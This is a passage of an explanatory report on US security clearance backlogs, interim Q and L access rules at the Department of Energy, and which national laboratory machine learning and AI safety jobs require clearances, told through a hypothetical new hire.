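In autumn 2024 DCSA's director, David Cattler, set up a "tiger team", a small group told to find steps in the investigation process that the agency could streamline. Cattler signed a memo on 19 February 2025 ordering staff to carry out its proposals by 20 April, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. The agency also paid for overtime, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does it Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025). By April the inventory was down to 222,700 cases. ExecutiveGov, a trade news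 site, reported that DCSA credited the team's changes and expected fewer than 200,000 cases by the end of September, a forecast it went on to beat by a wide margin.

The timing suggests that the team doesn't deserve all the credit for the decline. The quarterly count fell by 44,000 between September 2024 and March 2025, before the deadline for carrying out most of the proposals. That is nearly half of the decline for the whole fiscal year. Overtime and quick fixes that staff made before the memo may explain some of the early fall. Federal agencies were also cutting their workforces in 2025, which probably reduced requests for suitability investigations. The inventory alone doesn't show how much of the decline came from faster work and how much from fewer requests.

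The queue fell most steeply in the last quarter of 2025, from 162,000 cases to 109,000, during a shutdown that left much of the government without funding from 1 October to 12 November. DCSA pays for its investigations with customers' fees, so it may have been able to keep working while unfunded agencies sent it fewer requests. If requests fell by half for those 43 days and investigators kept their usual pace, that alone would account for the entire drop of about 53,000 cases. The queue was already shrinking quickly, so the real effect was presumably smaller. Some of the missing requests would have been for postponed hires, which would reach the queue in 2026.

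### Two counts for June 2026

The inventory fell to a low of 98,000 in January 2026 and was 100,696 at the end of March. It then rose, although DCSA had expected it to fall again over the summer and had a target of about 80,000 by the end of September. The Performance Accountability Council put it at 121,000 for April to June in its main quarterly report, and at over 152,000 in the supplement for the same quarter.

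Follow-up investigations probably account for most of the gap. When an automated check on a clearance holder turns up something serious, such as an arrest, DCSA may open an investigation to resolve it. These cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. Adding 27,000 to 121,000 gives 148,000, which is within a few thousand of the higher count. The two counts for earlier dates also fit the idea that one series covers only new applicants and the other is broader. However, a footnote in the supplement describes its inventory as initial cases only, which contradicts this reading, and the council has not explained the difference, so neither figure can be discarded.

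The size of the increase depends on which count is used. The supplement compares 152,000 with January's 98,000, an increase of 55 percent. If January's figure covered only new applicants, the fair comparison is with 121,000, and the increase is 23 percent. The lower count better measures how many people are in Ruth's position, but the higher one may better measure investigators' workload, since an agent looking into a clearance holder's arrest is unavailable to interview Ruth's neighbours.

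Besides follow-ups, new requests from the military and other agencies added to the backlog. Some were for seasonal hiring, and others came because agencies had decided existing posts needed a higher level of vetting. ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA officials mainly blamed demand for new investigations since February. The Department of Homeland Security doubled its preliminary determinations for Tier 5 cases in the quarter. That increase is directly relevant to Ruth because the people in those cases need the same lengthy investigation as a Q applicant.

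Investigations nevertheless got faster. The average for all high-risk cases fell from 108 days in January to March to 82 in April to June. As in 2025, the averages lagged behind the queue, but this time they fell while it grew, because most people whose cases closed in the spring had applied when the queue was near its shortest. At 2,720 completions a day, the January inventory would take 36 days to clear, compared with 44 days for 121,000 cases and 56 for 152,000. Unless DCSA has raised its pace, people who applied in the summer of 2026 will have waited longer than the spring averages suggest.

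### What the measures to shorten the queue have done

A measure can shrink the backlog only by reducing the number of new cases or raising the number finished each day. During the 2018 backlog, officials tried to raise output by concentrating investigators at places with many applicants. An agent who spends two weeks at one large site can interview dozens of applicants and their colleagues without driving between towns. The weapons laboratories suit this method because thousands of people work at each and many can vouch for one another. The backlog shrank afterwards, but other things also changed in those years, so the national count is not enough to tell how much the method contributed. Video interviews also save travel. DCSA (2026) plans to make them the default, but in February Overbaugh still listed them as work to be done, so they can't explain much of the backlog's decline in 2025.

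Continuous vetting reduces the number of new cases, because investigators look at a clearance holder again only when an alert seems to warrant it. Agencies requested 7,716 periodic reinvestigations from January to March 2025 and 73 from April to June 2026, and DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June.

The decline in periodic reinvestigations explains little of the recent change in the queue. DCSA was finishing about 250,000 investigations a quarter in 2025, so 7,716 reinvestigations were only 3 percent of its work. The large reduction in work came earlier, when agencies first moved clearance holders out of periodic reviews. Meanwhile, alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in spring 2025, according to Czyz. For every million people enrolled, the system generates about 11,300 new actionable alerts a quarter. The number of follow-up investigations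 open in June 2026 was more than three times the number of periodic reinvestigations agencies requested in early 2025. Contractors have complained about how DCSA manages the alerts, and *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency is gathering more information on how it resolves them.

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting catches problems three years sooner in high-risk positions and seven years sooner in moderate-risk ones. But closer scrutiny of existing staff can slow the entry of new staff, as the Department of Energy learned in 1985, and the alerts from continuous vetting can have the same effect.

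A service called eVetting automates some decisions after an investigation is finished. It applies rules approved by senior officials and clears the person if the file contains no issues or only minor ones. In 2025 it produced more than 102,000 favourable decisions at 34 agencies, and the council estimates that it saved 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case. It cannot shorten the investigation queue, because it starts only when an investigation ends. The rules so far cover Tier 3 and, since early 2026, Tier 2, a lower-level check for public trust jobs. An L applicant could benefit if the Department of Energy uses the service, but Ruth's Tier 5 case would not qualify.

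In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official describes software that makes very small decisions and passes them up to a person. Such a tool might read a credit file and flag the one overdue debt that needs an explanation. "Hours" can only refer to particular steps, because the average high-risk investigation still took 82 days in the quarter when the article appeared. DCSA wants at least ten AI pilots across the agency to be in regular use, with measurable savings in cost or time, by March 2027. The software's effect on applicants is a guess until DCSA publishes times for the same step with and without it.

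New investigation standards may matter more in the long run. They replace the five tiers with three, and the government hopes they will make investigations quicker to complete and easier to share between agencies. The FBI became the first agency approved to use them in April 2026, so they did not contribute to the 2025 fall. The other investigating agencies have until September 2027 to adopt them. Because the FBI investigates applicants for only a few Department of Energy posts, the standards will apply to most Q applicants only when DCSA adopts them.

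Better forms also help, but only slightly. DCSA has begun replacing the old questionnaires with a simpler one, and the share of applications that investigators reject fell from 3.9 percent in late 2025 to 2.9 percent in spring 2026. Each rejection adds an average of 12.5 days, so the improvement saves about three hours per applicant on average.

### Where the cases went next

After an investigation is finished, the file goes to an adjudicator, where it may have to wait again. Suppose adjudicators decide 1,000 cases a week, and investigators speed up and start sending them 1,150. After 20 weeks, 3,000 extra files are waiting, and each new one takes three weeks longer to reach a decision, even though the adjudicators are working as fast as before.

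Something similar seems to have happened to defence contractors in 2026, when adjudication times nearly doubled as investigations got shorter. The tiger team had planned to work on adjudication after investigations, and the agency promised in its June 2026 plan to sort cases by risk so that adjudicators spend less time on easy ones.

The Department of Energy has had this kind of pile-up before. In early 1992, as its reinvestigation backlog shrank, its adjudicators took almost four months on average. There was no such pile-up at the end of 2025, when Q adjudications averaged 29 days. The slow decisions in October, which averaged roughly 55 days, are harder to explain. The shutdown began on October 1, so it could have added at most 31 days to any case decided that month.

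Those figures end just before DCSA's high-risk investigations sped up. The average time for the fastest 90 percent fell from 108 days in late 2025 to 67 in spring 2026, so finished files probably reached the department faster. The department decided about 11,400 new contractor cases in 2025, or 31 a day. At that rate, 500 extra files would add about 16 days to everyone's wait.

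## What a new hire may do before the final clearance

Livermore can put Ruth on its payroll months before the Department of Energy decides on her Q clearance, and it can usually let her onto part of the site. But it can't show her the weapon simulations it hired her to work on unless the department grants her interim access, which has strict rules. Until she has access, her value to the laboratory depends on how much useful unclassified work it can find for her.

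### Employment, entry and access

Livermore decides whether to hire Ruth. She would work for a contractor, so she doesn't need a federal finding to start being paid, although the laboratory may choose to make her start date depend on one.

A new hire needs a badge to enter the site and use its computers. The Department of Energy's personnel security order, Order 472.2A, sets the tests for the standard federal identity card. Officials must refuse a card if they can't verify who the applicant is, suspect a link to terrorism, or have reason to think the applicant would misuse the card, protected information or government computers. If the applicant has no clearance, they may also consider misconduct in earlier jobs, dishonesty, and drug or alcohol abuse. The card is much easier to get than a clearance, and non-citizens can qualify. A foreign researcher who has lived in the United States for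 the past three years goes through a Tier 1 investigation, the lightest kind. A more recent arrival can get only a local badge, at a senior official's discretion, after a fingerprint check and searches of FBI, terrorist-screening and immigration records. A French researcher who could never hold a Q clearance might therefore work on open projects at a weapons laboratory, subject to the department's separate rules on foreign nationals.

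Even with a badge, uncleared staff need an escort in security areas, and the laboratory may not request a clearance just to avoid escorting them. Since August 2026, Order 470.7 has required each site to set out its own procedures in a security plan. An approved plan has the force of a Department of Energy order, so a laboratory that violates it and exposes classified material risks a civil penalty. Security managers therefore have reason to be cautious about where they seat someone like Ruth.

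| Decision | Who makes it | Employment | Entry to the site | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer, after the laboratory's own checks | Laboratory | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| Badge for uncleared staff | Department, with local rules at each site | No effect | Open areas; security areas with an escort | No |
| Preliminary determination | Hiring agency | Lets the person start work | Depends on the badge | No |
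| Interim Q or L | Department | No effect | Depends on the site's rules | Yes, with some categories closed |
| Final Q or L | Department | No effect | Depends on the site's rules | Yes, where the person has a need-to-know |

### Interim Q and L access

Ruth can't ask for interim access herself. Her managers may request it when they justify her clearance, and the federal head of her part of the department must approve the request in writing. The NNSA clearance office then decides.

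The Department of Energy requires the request to explain why making Ruth wait would seriously delay or interfere with a project essential to one of the department's programmes, and why the laboratory can't get a qualified person who already has the clearance. A shortage of machine learning researchers helps with the second point. The first is harder to argue for a new graduate, because few essential projects stall because they lack one junior employee. A laboratory could make a better case for a senior specialist hired to rescue a particular piece of work.

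The clearance office then reads Ruth's questionnaire and any earlier file on her. If it finds any information of security concern, it must refuse interim access and let the case proceed at the normal pace. In a final decision, an adjudicator can weigh an old debt against evidence that the applicant is paying it off, but the interim rule has no such step. Department officials told GAO that most of their cases in the early 1990s contained something that needed clearing up. Many of those problems presumably came to light only during the investigation, so fewer applicants would fail on the form alone, but the need for a clean file is clearly still a real obstacle.

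For interim L access, the office must review the form favourably, verify citizenship and get a satisfactory result from an FBI fingerprint check. Interim Q access also requires searches of FBI files for the applicant's name and of the National Crime Information Center, a police database. The department must already have asked DCSA to carry out the full investigation and expedite it, so an applicant who qualifies for interim access may also get her final clearance sooner. The order sets no deadline for the interim decision.

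An interim Q can give access to Restricted Data, but the order excludes some categories unless the office in charge of each agrees: special access programmes, Sensitive Compartmented Information, cryptographic and communications security material, NATO information and the Sigma categories of nuclear weapon data. Much of what a weapons researcher wants to see may fall under a Sigma category, and the NNSA office in charge can refuse access because her investigation is unfinished, so Ruth could have an interim Q and still be unable to open her training data.

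The department can cancel interim access at any point if a concern arises. The new hire can't appeal, and the laboratory must bar her from classified work at once. But the investigation continues, and she can still receive the final clearance. Interim access also ends if the department refuses her the final clearance.

The department must record every interim grant in national databases, but the order doesn't require it to publish a total. The Performance Accountability Council's supplement of clearance metrics doesn't report interim access either, so nobody outside the government can say what share of Q applicants receive it. The wording of the rules suggests that the share is small. Even Berkeley Lab, an open science laboratory with little classified work, requests interim access only in "mission-critical situations", according to its *Requirements and Policies Manual*.

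Defence contractors work under a more generous system. According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, the agency makes the interim decision as the investigation begins, and the result generally lasts until the investigation ends. A candidate who has heard that interim clearances are routine in the defence industry should not expect the same at Livermore. A defence interim clearance might also be of little use there, because an interim Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, according to *Interim Security Clearance*, a blog post on a job board for cleared workers.

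### Directive 8 and the older fast routes

The department's rules apply a government-wide policy, Security Executive Agent Directive 8, set out in *Temporary Eligibility* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2020). The directive covers three kinds of temporary access to classified information, along with temporary permission to hold a sensitive post or move to a more sensitive one. In June 2021 the energy secretary issued a memorandum to put the directive into effect, and a year later the department moved those instructions into Order 472.2A.

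| | Interim access | Temporary upgrade | One-time access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it suits | A new applicant | Someone with a lower clearance | An expert with rare knowledge |
| Main test | Serious delay to an essential project, and no cleared substitute | An urgent need that is unlikely to recur | National security interest |
| Longest duration | Until the final decision | 180 days | One year, or less if the task ends |
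| Main restriction | Special categories need separate approval | Only specified information, under a cleared supervisor | Almost no use of classified computers |

A temporary upgrade could help a researcher who already has an L clearance or a Pentagon Secret clearance and suddenly needs to see Secret Restricted Data. The laboratory must certify the need, the federal site manager must agree, and the clearance office decides. The upgrade doesn't help a new hire who has no clearance to upgrade.

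One-time access looks more promising for a scarce specialist, but the Department of Energy forbids using it to fill a post that would otherwise need a clearance or to replace interim access. The holder also can't use classified computer systems except under very limited conditions, with continuous monitoring. An explosives expert might read a report and give an opinion on those terms, but someone who trains models could do very little.

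Directive 8 replaced a standard from 1997. An older text on the Federation of American Scientists website, apparently that standard, required less for temporary L access. The applicant had to complete a questionnaire, and the department had to review it favourably and request an expedited investigation, but it did not have to wait for the result of any outside check. Order 472.2A now requires the department to wait for the fingerprint result, so on paper the minimum for interim L access has become stricter.

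In 2009 a Department of Energy headquarters office ran an Accelerated Access Authorization Program alongside the ordinary interim programme, according to a list of the office's duties on a department web page. The current order contains no route by that name, and each of its three temporary routes has a different purpose or a demanding test of need. Interim access is the nearest surviving equivalent. Under the order, a laboratory that wants to speed up access for a whole class of recruits, such as everyone joining an AI group, must argue for each person separately.

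### What the 24-day figure measures

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people going through vetting across the government don't have to wait for a final decision before they start work. For high-risk posts, the group that includes Tier 5 cases, the council's main quarterly report gives an average of about 24 days for a preliminary determination in April to June 2026. That is close to an ordinary notice period, but a preliminary determination does not give access to classified information, so the average does not measure the wait for a Q clearance.

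A preliminary determination is a decision to let someone start work while the investigation continues, based on partial evidence such as a clean form, fingerprints and a few informative record checks. The agency accepts some risk in having the person on staff, but the decision does not make the person eligible to see classified information.

Under the Department of Energy's rules for its own federal employees, a manager can ask to waive the usual investigation before appointment if the post meets an immediate national security need and a delay would harm the mission. The clearance office reviews the candidate's form and the first checks, and the personnel office decides. If the candidate starts early, managers must keep her away from classified information and from the duties that make the post sensitive until she has her clearance. A federal hire could therefore start work in week four and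 be barred from the main part of her job for the next several months.

Restricted Data has a further legal obstacle, because only the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Pentagon and NASA can grant access to it, each for the information under its own control. The eCFR's *Supplement to this rule*, a section of the federal security regulations for contractors, lists these agencies and adds that some requirements for Restricted Data exceed those for other classified information. A preliminary determination at the Department of Homeland Security, however quick, does not give access to nuclear weapon data. At Livermore, Ruth would still need an interim or final Q, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, plus a separate certification for some Sigma categories.

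The averages are also weak evidence of how quickly people start work. There is no central database, so the council collects the numbers from each agency by hand and can't fully audit them. About half of agencies responded in the previous quarter. If those agencies employed half of the workers concerned, the true share who can start early could be anywhere from 40 percent, if nobody at the other agencies can, to 90 percent, if everybody there can. Agencies with slow or chaotic hiring may also be the least able to respond.

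Agencies also measure the time inconsistently, and the mix of jobs changes from quarter to quarter. The Department of Agriculture tripled its Tier 1 determinations in spring 2026, which raised the total but is not evidence about Q applicants. The main report splits the results by tier, which keeps that problem out of the 24-day average, but some agencies are still missing and agencies still measure time differently. The average for high-risk posts is also oddly low, already far below the 45 days that agencies have until September 2028 to achieve for most such cases. The agencies that report may be unusually fast, or some of them may start counting late.

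Even if the 24-day figure is accurate, it is the wrong one to compare with the 141 days an average Q case takes. If both periods started on the same day, Ruth would be an employee without a clearance for 117 days.

### Starting on unclassified work

The laboratory decides what Ruth does in those four months. She might build a model on published physics data and later adapt it to classified simulations, improve software used in both classified and unclassified projects, or test commercial models on unclassified tasks. Her project is probably easy to split into unclassified and classified work, because much of machine learning engineering is preparing data, writing training code and fixing errors, all of which she can practise on unclassified examples. A project is harder to split when its main difficulty lies in the classified data. For example, a researcher can't use an unclassified substitute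 to find out why a model fails on a particular weapon simulation.

Sandia's guidance for clearance applicants allows for uncleared staff. When a manager withdraws a pending clearance request, the manager must state in the notice whether the person still needs an "uncleared authorization" and a badge. According to the same page, the withdrawal has no bearing on employment. This does not guarantee every new hire an early start, and Los Alamos and Livermore may make their own arrangements under the order. A candidate at any of the three should ask for a start date and a description of the first project in writing, since a recruiter who says "you can start before you're cleared" could mean either a research job or a few months of training courses.

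Such a start is easier at a laboratory with an open campus, an area outside the security fence where uncleared employees, students and foreign visitors can work without escorts. The department's rules distinguish open areas from security areas, but each site draws the boundary. The laboratory has to pay for offices, networks and computing outside the fence, even though it may already have better machines inside. Working there also separates Ruth from her team. If her future colleagues spend their days in a secure building with no outside network, she may learn little about the work she is waiting to join.

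Early starts also cost the laboratory money. If it paid Ruth $150,000 a year, an invented figure, her salary over 141 days would come to about $58,000. If her temporary work were worth half as much to the laboratory as her intended work, the laboratory would lose about $29,000, plus the time of any cleared colleague who had to escort her. Delaying her start until she is cleared would avoid that loss, but she would need other income for nearly five months and might accept a rival offer. When suitable candidates are rare, the laboratory would probably lose less by paying her for less valuable work than by making her wait.

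Ruth has to follow reporting rules as soon as she applies. The Department of Energy requires applicants, like clearance holders, to report personal foreign trips before they leave, with an itinerary, a passport number and the names of any foreign travelling companions. They must also report close continuing relationships with foreigners, and any foreigner they live with for more than 30 days, even a flatmate. They have three working days to report an arrest, a new foreign bank account or a debt more than 120 days overdue. Someone from an international doctoral programme may find these rules intrusive, particularly while she can't yet do the work that justifies them. But the rules don't forbid foreign travel or friendships, and she doesn't have to report casual contact.

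### Clearing students during internships

A laboratory could avoid much of the wait by clearing people while they are still student interns. Because of the ban on pools of cleared employees, the internship must involve classified work.

A 12-week summer internship (84 days) is shorter than the average wait for a Q clearance, which was 141 days in late 2025, plus up to 15 for the questionnaire. To have a Q by the last day of the internship, a student would have to begin the form about ten weeks before the first day. To have it for half the summer, she would have to begin 16 weeks before, in mid-February for an early June start. For an L, she would have to begin nine or ten weeks before to have it for half the summer. A student whose case was slow would finish the internship without seeing any classified material.

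If an intern's placement ends before her investigation does and she no longer needs the clearance, the Department of Energy must immediately tell the investigators to stop. The laboratory can keep the investigation going by keeping her on part-time, if she has real classified duties to return to. Longer placements suit the clearance process better than summer ones.

A Q clearance from a student placement can save a great deal of time later. It normally ends when the student leaves, but the department may let her keep it if the laboratory confirms that she will return within 90 days to a post that needs one. After a longer gap, she can use the route for former holders, which is open for 24 months. For example, suppose Omar, a doctoral student, receives a Q during a placement that ends in late August 2027. If he graduates and joins the laboratory in June 2029, 21 months later, he can regain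 it without a new investigation, though he has to complete the questionnaire again and pass another drug test. If he doesn't finish his thesis until that autumn, the 24 months will have passed and he will have to start the clearance process from the beginning.

Early clearance requires Omar to complete an intrusive form and commit to one employer for longer during his studies. The laboratory has to find classified work for him and someone to supervise it. The department generally pays for processing, so it loses that money if he joins a technology company after his doctorate. The laboratory risks less than the department, which may make early clearance more attractive to it than to the government as a whole.

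### Hiring people who already have a clearance

Reciprocity is the fastest route for those who qualify. When someone has a suitable clearance from another agency, the Department of Energy must decide within five working days whether to accept it. That period starts when the clearance office receives the case for security processing. The applicant still needs a written justification and a recent drug test. The deadline does not cover ordinary hiring procedures, any extra investigative checks or the time needed to obtain an old investigation file, so the wait can last well over a week even when the department meets it.

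The department doesn't have to accept a clearance that is suspended, or one that another agency granted on an interim basis or with a recorded exception. In some of these cases, the office can still approve the person after reviewing the old investigation, if that investigation is less than seven years old and the latest questionnaire raises no concerns. An older investigation may be enough if automated checks have replaced the person's periodic reinvestigation.

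Moves within the department should be easier still, because a clearance from any of its security offices is valid throughout it. A Q clearance holder who moves from Los Alamos to Livermore must have a need-to-know there but does not need a second clearance. The paperwork can still take time, and Berkeley Lab asks for at least 30 days' notice of a transfer.

There is little evidence on how long agencies take to transfer clearances in practice. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes up to two days to authorise transfers within the Pentagon, but it doesn't yet have reliable figures for the rest of government. The larger limitation is that reciprocity only helps a laboratory recruit people who are already cleared, from defence contractors, the military and other laboratories. It doesn't help with a researcher whose whole career has been at a university or a commercial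 AI company. Laboratories that rely heavily on reciprocity will also spend much of their recruiting effort taking cleared staff from one another.

### If the department refuses the clearance

Livermore may keep Ruth on if she is refused a clearance, but that depends largely on what she did while waiting. If she worked on an unclassified project that still needs her, the laboratory can leave her there. It has much less reason to keep her if she was given fill-in tasks until her real work could begin. A candidate who can negotiate therefore has reason to consider the quality of the unclassified post as well as its start date.

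She could also lose her badge. Under the Department of Energy's rules, a refused clearance may be enough reason to deny or revoke a federal identity card, even for someone who stays employed. A laboratory therefore can't fully guarantee a promise to move an unsuccessful applicant to open work. The department must explain its decision on the card and give her 30 days to respond, and a panel of three federal employees hears any appeal.

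Other agencies can also see a refusal in the national databases. Withdrawing a request before a decision is far less serious. Sandia tells applicants that withdrawals generally don't count against them and don't prevent a later application. If Ruth gives up in the fourth month and goes to a technology company, she can apply again through a future employer, but the wait will probably start over.

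## What job advertisements and programme documents show about AI safety roles

Ruth could have avoided the wait by taking a different job at the same laboratory. In 2026 Livermore advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to help make machine learning models safer and more trustworthy, and the job required no clearance. The advertisement, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Machine Learning*, lists "AI Safety & Security" first among its project areas. Most comparable posts do need a clearance. Of 22 machine learning advertisements that the three weapons laboratories published in 2025 and 2026, two required an active clearance on the first day, 14 required the ability to obtain one, five required none, and one covered both cleared and uncleared posts.

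The laboratories tend to write about credibility, trustworthiness or assurance, meaning evidence that a model is reliable enough for the decision someone will base on it. They seldom use the phrase "AI safety", but the daily work overlaps heavily with safety research at AI companies. Both involve evaluation (measuring what a model can do), robustness (how it behaves on unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (how it arrives at its output). The purpose often differs, because a weapons laboratory has to worry that a model will get the physics wrong.

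### A test based on data, machine and desk

Job titles are a poor guide to whether a post needs a clearance. More useful indicators are whether the work uses classified data, runs on a classified computer, or simply takes place in a restricted building.

Researchers who use classified data need a clearance that covers it, which for Secret Restricted Data means a Q clearance. Whether a project requires a clearance also depends on the model's output, because a tester who gets a commercial chatbot to produce a correct weapon design detail may have created Restricted Data on an ordinary laptop.

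Anyone who uses a classified computer needs a clearance, even to run a published model on published data, because the network holds other people's classified information. The level of clearance depends on what the network is allowed to hold.

Physical access is the easiest problem to solve. The laboratory can escort a researcher who uses public data on an ordinary computer, or seat her outside the fence. It may still require a clearance in case she comes across classified information by accident. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI Solutions Engineer* (2026) looks like such a case. The engineer would connect language models to finance, personnel and procurement systems, could work from home at least one day a week, and must be able to obtain an L clearance "in the future". None of the listed duties involves weapon data. Livermore doesn't explain the requirement, which may have another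 reason, such as sensitive business records.

When an advertisement leaves it unclear whether the data are classified, the working arrangements can help. Employees may not do classified work at home, so a job with a hybrid schedule must include unclassified tasks, which a new hire can probably start while waiting for a clearance. A strict on-site rule is weaker evidence that the work is classified, since managers may want people in the office for other reasons.

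### What the laboratories advertised

Only Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory required new hires to hold a clearance on their first day. Its *Senior Computer Scientist* (2026) was for an expert in large-scale computing to support continuing security missions, and its *Applied Statistics Researcher* (2025) included the requirement in the job title. Livermore would accept an active Top Secret clearance from another agency instead of a Q clearance. Ruth could not apply for either post, whatever her skills. These advertisements seem to conflict with the Department of Energy's ban on choosing candidates by clearance status. Los Alamos was more cautious and listed an active clearance only as desirable in four advertisements.

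For most jobs, the laboratory hires first and requests the clearance afterwards. Livermore's standard phrase is "Anticipated DOE Q clearance", and the laboratory says it will start a federal background investigation once it has selected someone. Sandia requires the "ability to obtain and maintain" a Q clearance. Los Alamos writes "Position will be cleared to this level".

Eight of the 14 posts in this group were at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Two belonged to its Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence group. *Senior Artificial Intelligence Research Scientist (Scientist 4)* was for a recognised expert in a field such as explainable machine learning or robustness testing, and *Artificial Intelligence Integration Engineer (Scientist 1/2)* was for someone to speed up stages of the nuclear weapons lifecycle with language models. *AI/ML Trustworthiness and Simulation Credibility Scientist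 3/4* involved checking AI models for use in physics simulations. *Research Engineer (Scientist 1/2)* was for an engineer in the lab's Trustworthy and Reliable AI Laboratory, and *AI R&D Science/Engineering Project Leader 1* was for a project manager to work with a team that studies AI and catastrophic threats. The other three were postdoctoral posts. *Applied Statistics and Machine Learning Postdoc* was about detecting anomalies in nuclear processing facilities, *Postdoctoral Research Associate for AI and Computer Vision* about nuclear forensics, and *Model Based Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence Post-Doc* about engineering.

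Livermore advertised for a *Machine Learning Software Developer* (2026) to build software agents that study supply-chain threats to critical systems, and for a *Research Scientist* (2026) specializing in computer vision. The Sandia National Laboratories role closest to AI safety was *Experienced AI Credibility Researcher*, which covered evaluation, robustness, interpretability and human oversight. Sandia also sought people who can attack and defend AI models (*Early Career R&D AI Researcher, Onsite*) and postdoctoral researchers to build and test large models (*Postdoctoral Appointee*).

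As with the AI safety postdoc, Livermore required no clearance for the jobs it advertised as *Bridging AI with Scientific Simulations* (2025), *Deep Learning for Earth System Modeling Evaluation* (2026) and *Machine Learning Research Engineer*. Sandia required none for another *Postdoctoral Appointee*, who would use AI to improve security measures. One Los Alamos National Laboratory advertisement for postdoctoral work on AI and materials offered some posts that require no clearance and others that require the ability to obtain a Q clearance.

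| Clearance | Laboratory | Post | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Q or Top Secret on the first day | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Senior computer scientist | May 2026 |
| Active Q or Top Secret on the first day | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Applied statistics researcher | September 2025 |
| Able to obtain Q and SCI | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Research engineer, trustworthy AI | July 2026 |
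| Able to obtain Q and SCI | Los Alamos National Laboratory | AI project leader | August 2026 |
| Able to obtain Q and SCI | Los Alamos National Laboratory | AI integration engineer | December 2025 |
| Able to obtain Q and SCI | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Computer vision scientist | May 2026 |
| Able to obtain Q | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Senior AI scientist | 2025 |
| Able to obtain Q | Los Alamos National Laboratory | AI trustworthiness scientist | Late 2025 |
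| Able to obtain Q | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Postdoc, statistics and machine learning | 2026 |
| Able to obtain Q | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Postdoc, computer vision | August 2026 |
| Able to obtain Q | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Postdoc, systems engineering and AI | July 2026 |
| Able to obtain Q | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Machine learning software developer | May 2026 |
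| Able to obtain Q | Sandia National Laboratories | AI credibility researcher | Mid-2026 |
| Able to obtain Q | Sandia National Laboratories | Postdoc, AI modelling | November 2025 |
| Able to obtain Q | Sandia National Laboratories | Early-career AI security researcher | March 2026 |
| Able to obtain L | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | AI engineer, business systems | April 2026 |
| Q for some posts, none for others | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Postdoc, AI and materials | August 2026 |
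| None | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Postdoc, AI safety and other projects | 2026 |
| None | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Postdoc, AI and simulations | October 2025 |
| None | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Postdoc, evaluation of Earth system models | March 2026 |
| None | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Machine learning research engineer | Mid-2026 |
| None | Sandia National Laboratories | Postdoc, AI for security | April 2026 |

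Clearance requirements differed most clearly between permanent or long-term staff and postdocs. Twelve of the 13 staff posts needed a clearance, but only four of the nine postdoctoral advertisements required one for every hire. At Livermore, four of the nine posts needed no clearance, while every Los Alamos advertisement required a Q clearance for at least some hires.

Eight of the advertisements involve AI safety work, if that is defined broadly to include testing, securing or explaining models, or helping a team that does. All of these posts except Livermore's AI safety postdoc require a Q clearance.

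Four posts also require access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and the 141-day average for a Q clearance excludes the time for that approval. Sandia lists the ability to obtain SCI access as desirable for two more posts and warns that getting it may involve a polygraph.

The clearance requirement is especially easy to miss in Los Alamos's advertisements. For the AI trustworthiness scientist and the statistics postdoc, the laboratory listed the ability to obtain a Q clearance only among the desired qualifications, then stated near the end that the position requires one. For the computer vision postdoc, it left the clearance out of the qualifications. A foreign researcher could prepare an application before discovering that she is ineligible.

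These 22 advertisements are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of all laboratory AI jobs need a clearance. Six are job-board copies, which may differ from the laboratories' current versions. Los Alamos doesn't date its advertisements, so its dates in the table are approximate. One advertisement can lead to several hires. Sandia, for example, expected to take on multiple people for its AI modelling work. Internal transfers don't appear, and there are probably many. According to MICDE's *Earl Lawrence*, a profile of a Los Alamos chief scientist on a University of Michigan site, the laboratory spends $20 million a year on an internal AI project that involves more than 100 of its scientists.

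Readers also can't tell from an advertisement how much of the job is classified. A laboratory may ask for a Q clearance because the new hire will see weapon designs every day, or because they might need to see one in their third year.

### How the test applies to particular kinds of work

| Work | Classified data | Classified machine | Restricted desk | Likely requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability or robustness research on open models | No | No | Sometimes | None, unless the team also does classified work |
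| Judging a commercial model's answers about nuclear weapons | Yes | Usually | Usually | Q |
| Building a filter for nuclear weapons conversations | Apparently not | No | No | None |
| Biological or chemical risk evaluation with published science | No | No | Sometimes | None |
| Biological or chemical risk evaluation with intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Q and SCI at Los Alamos |
| Assurance of models in weapons simulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Q, and further approval for Sigma data |
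| Supporting models on a Secret Restricted Data computer | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Q |

### Research on open models

Anyone can download an open model and study it on an unclassified computer. A researcher needs no classified information to look for the internal features behind a model's false answers, or to measure how small changes in a prompt affect it. Livermore's AI safety postdoc is a job of this type. The laboratory wants experience in areas such as language models, robustness and explainable AI, and expects the postdoc to publish.

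Los Alamos has offered similar work without requiring a clearance. In *AI Test and Evaluation Postdoc*, an advertisement probably from 2024 and so not among the 22, the laboratory sought someone to develop tests for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that users adapt to particular tasks. The postdoc would also have identified data too different from a model's training data for its answers to be trustworthy. Los Alamos required no clearance even though the work was meant to prepare such models for "high consequence scenarios".

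Sandia's AI credibility researcher would use many of the same methods and also publish papers, but needs a Q clearance. This seems to be because the team supports Sandia's nuclear deterrence work. Its members presumably develop methods in the open and then apply them to classified systems. Someone who strongly prefers open research therefore has good reason to ask which projects would pay her salary, because the funding source will probably matter more than the research topic.

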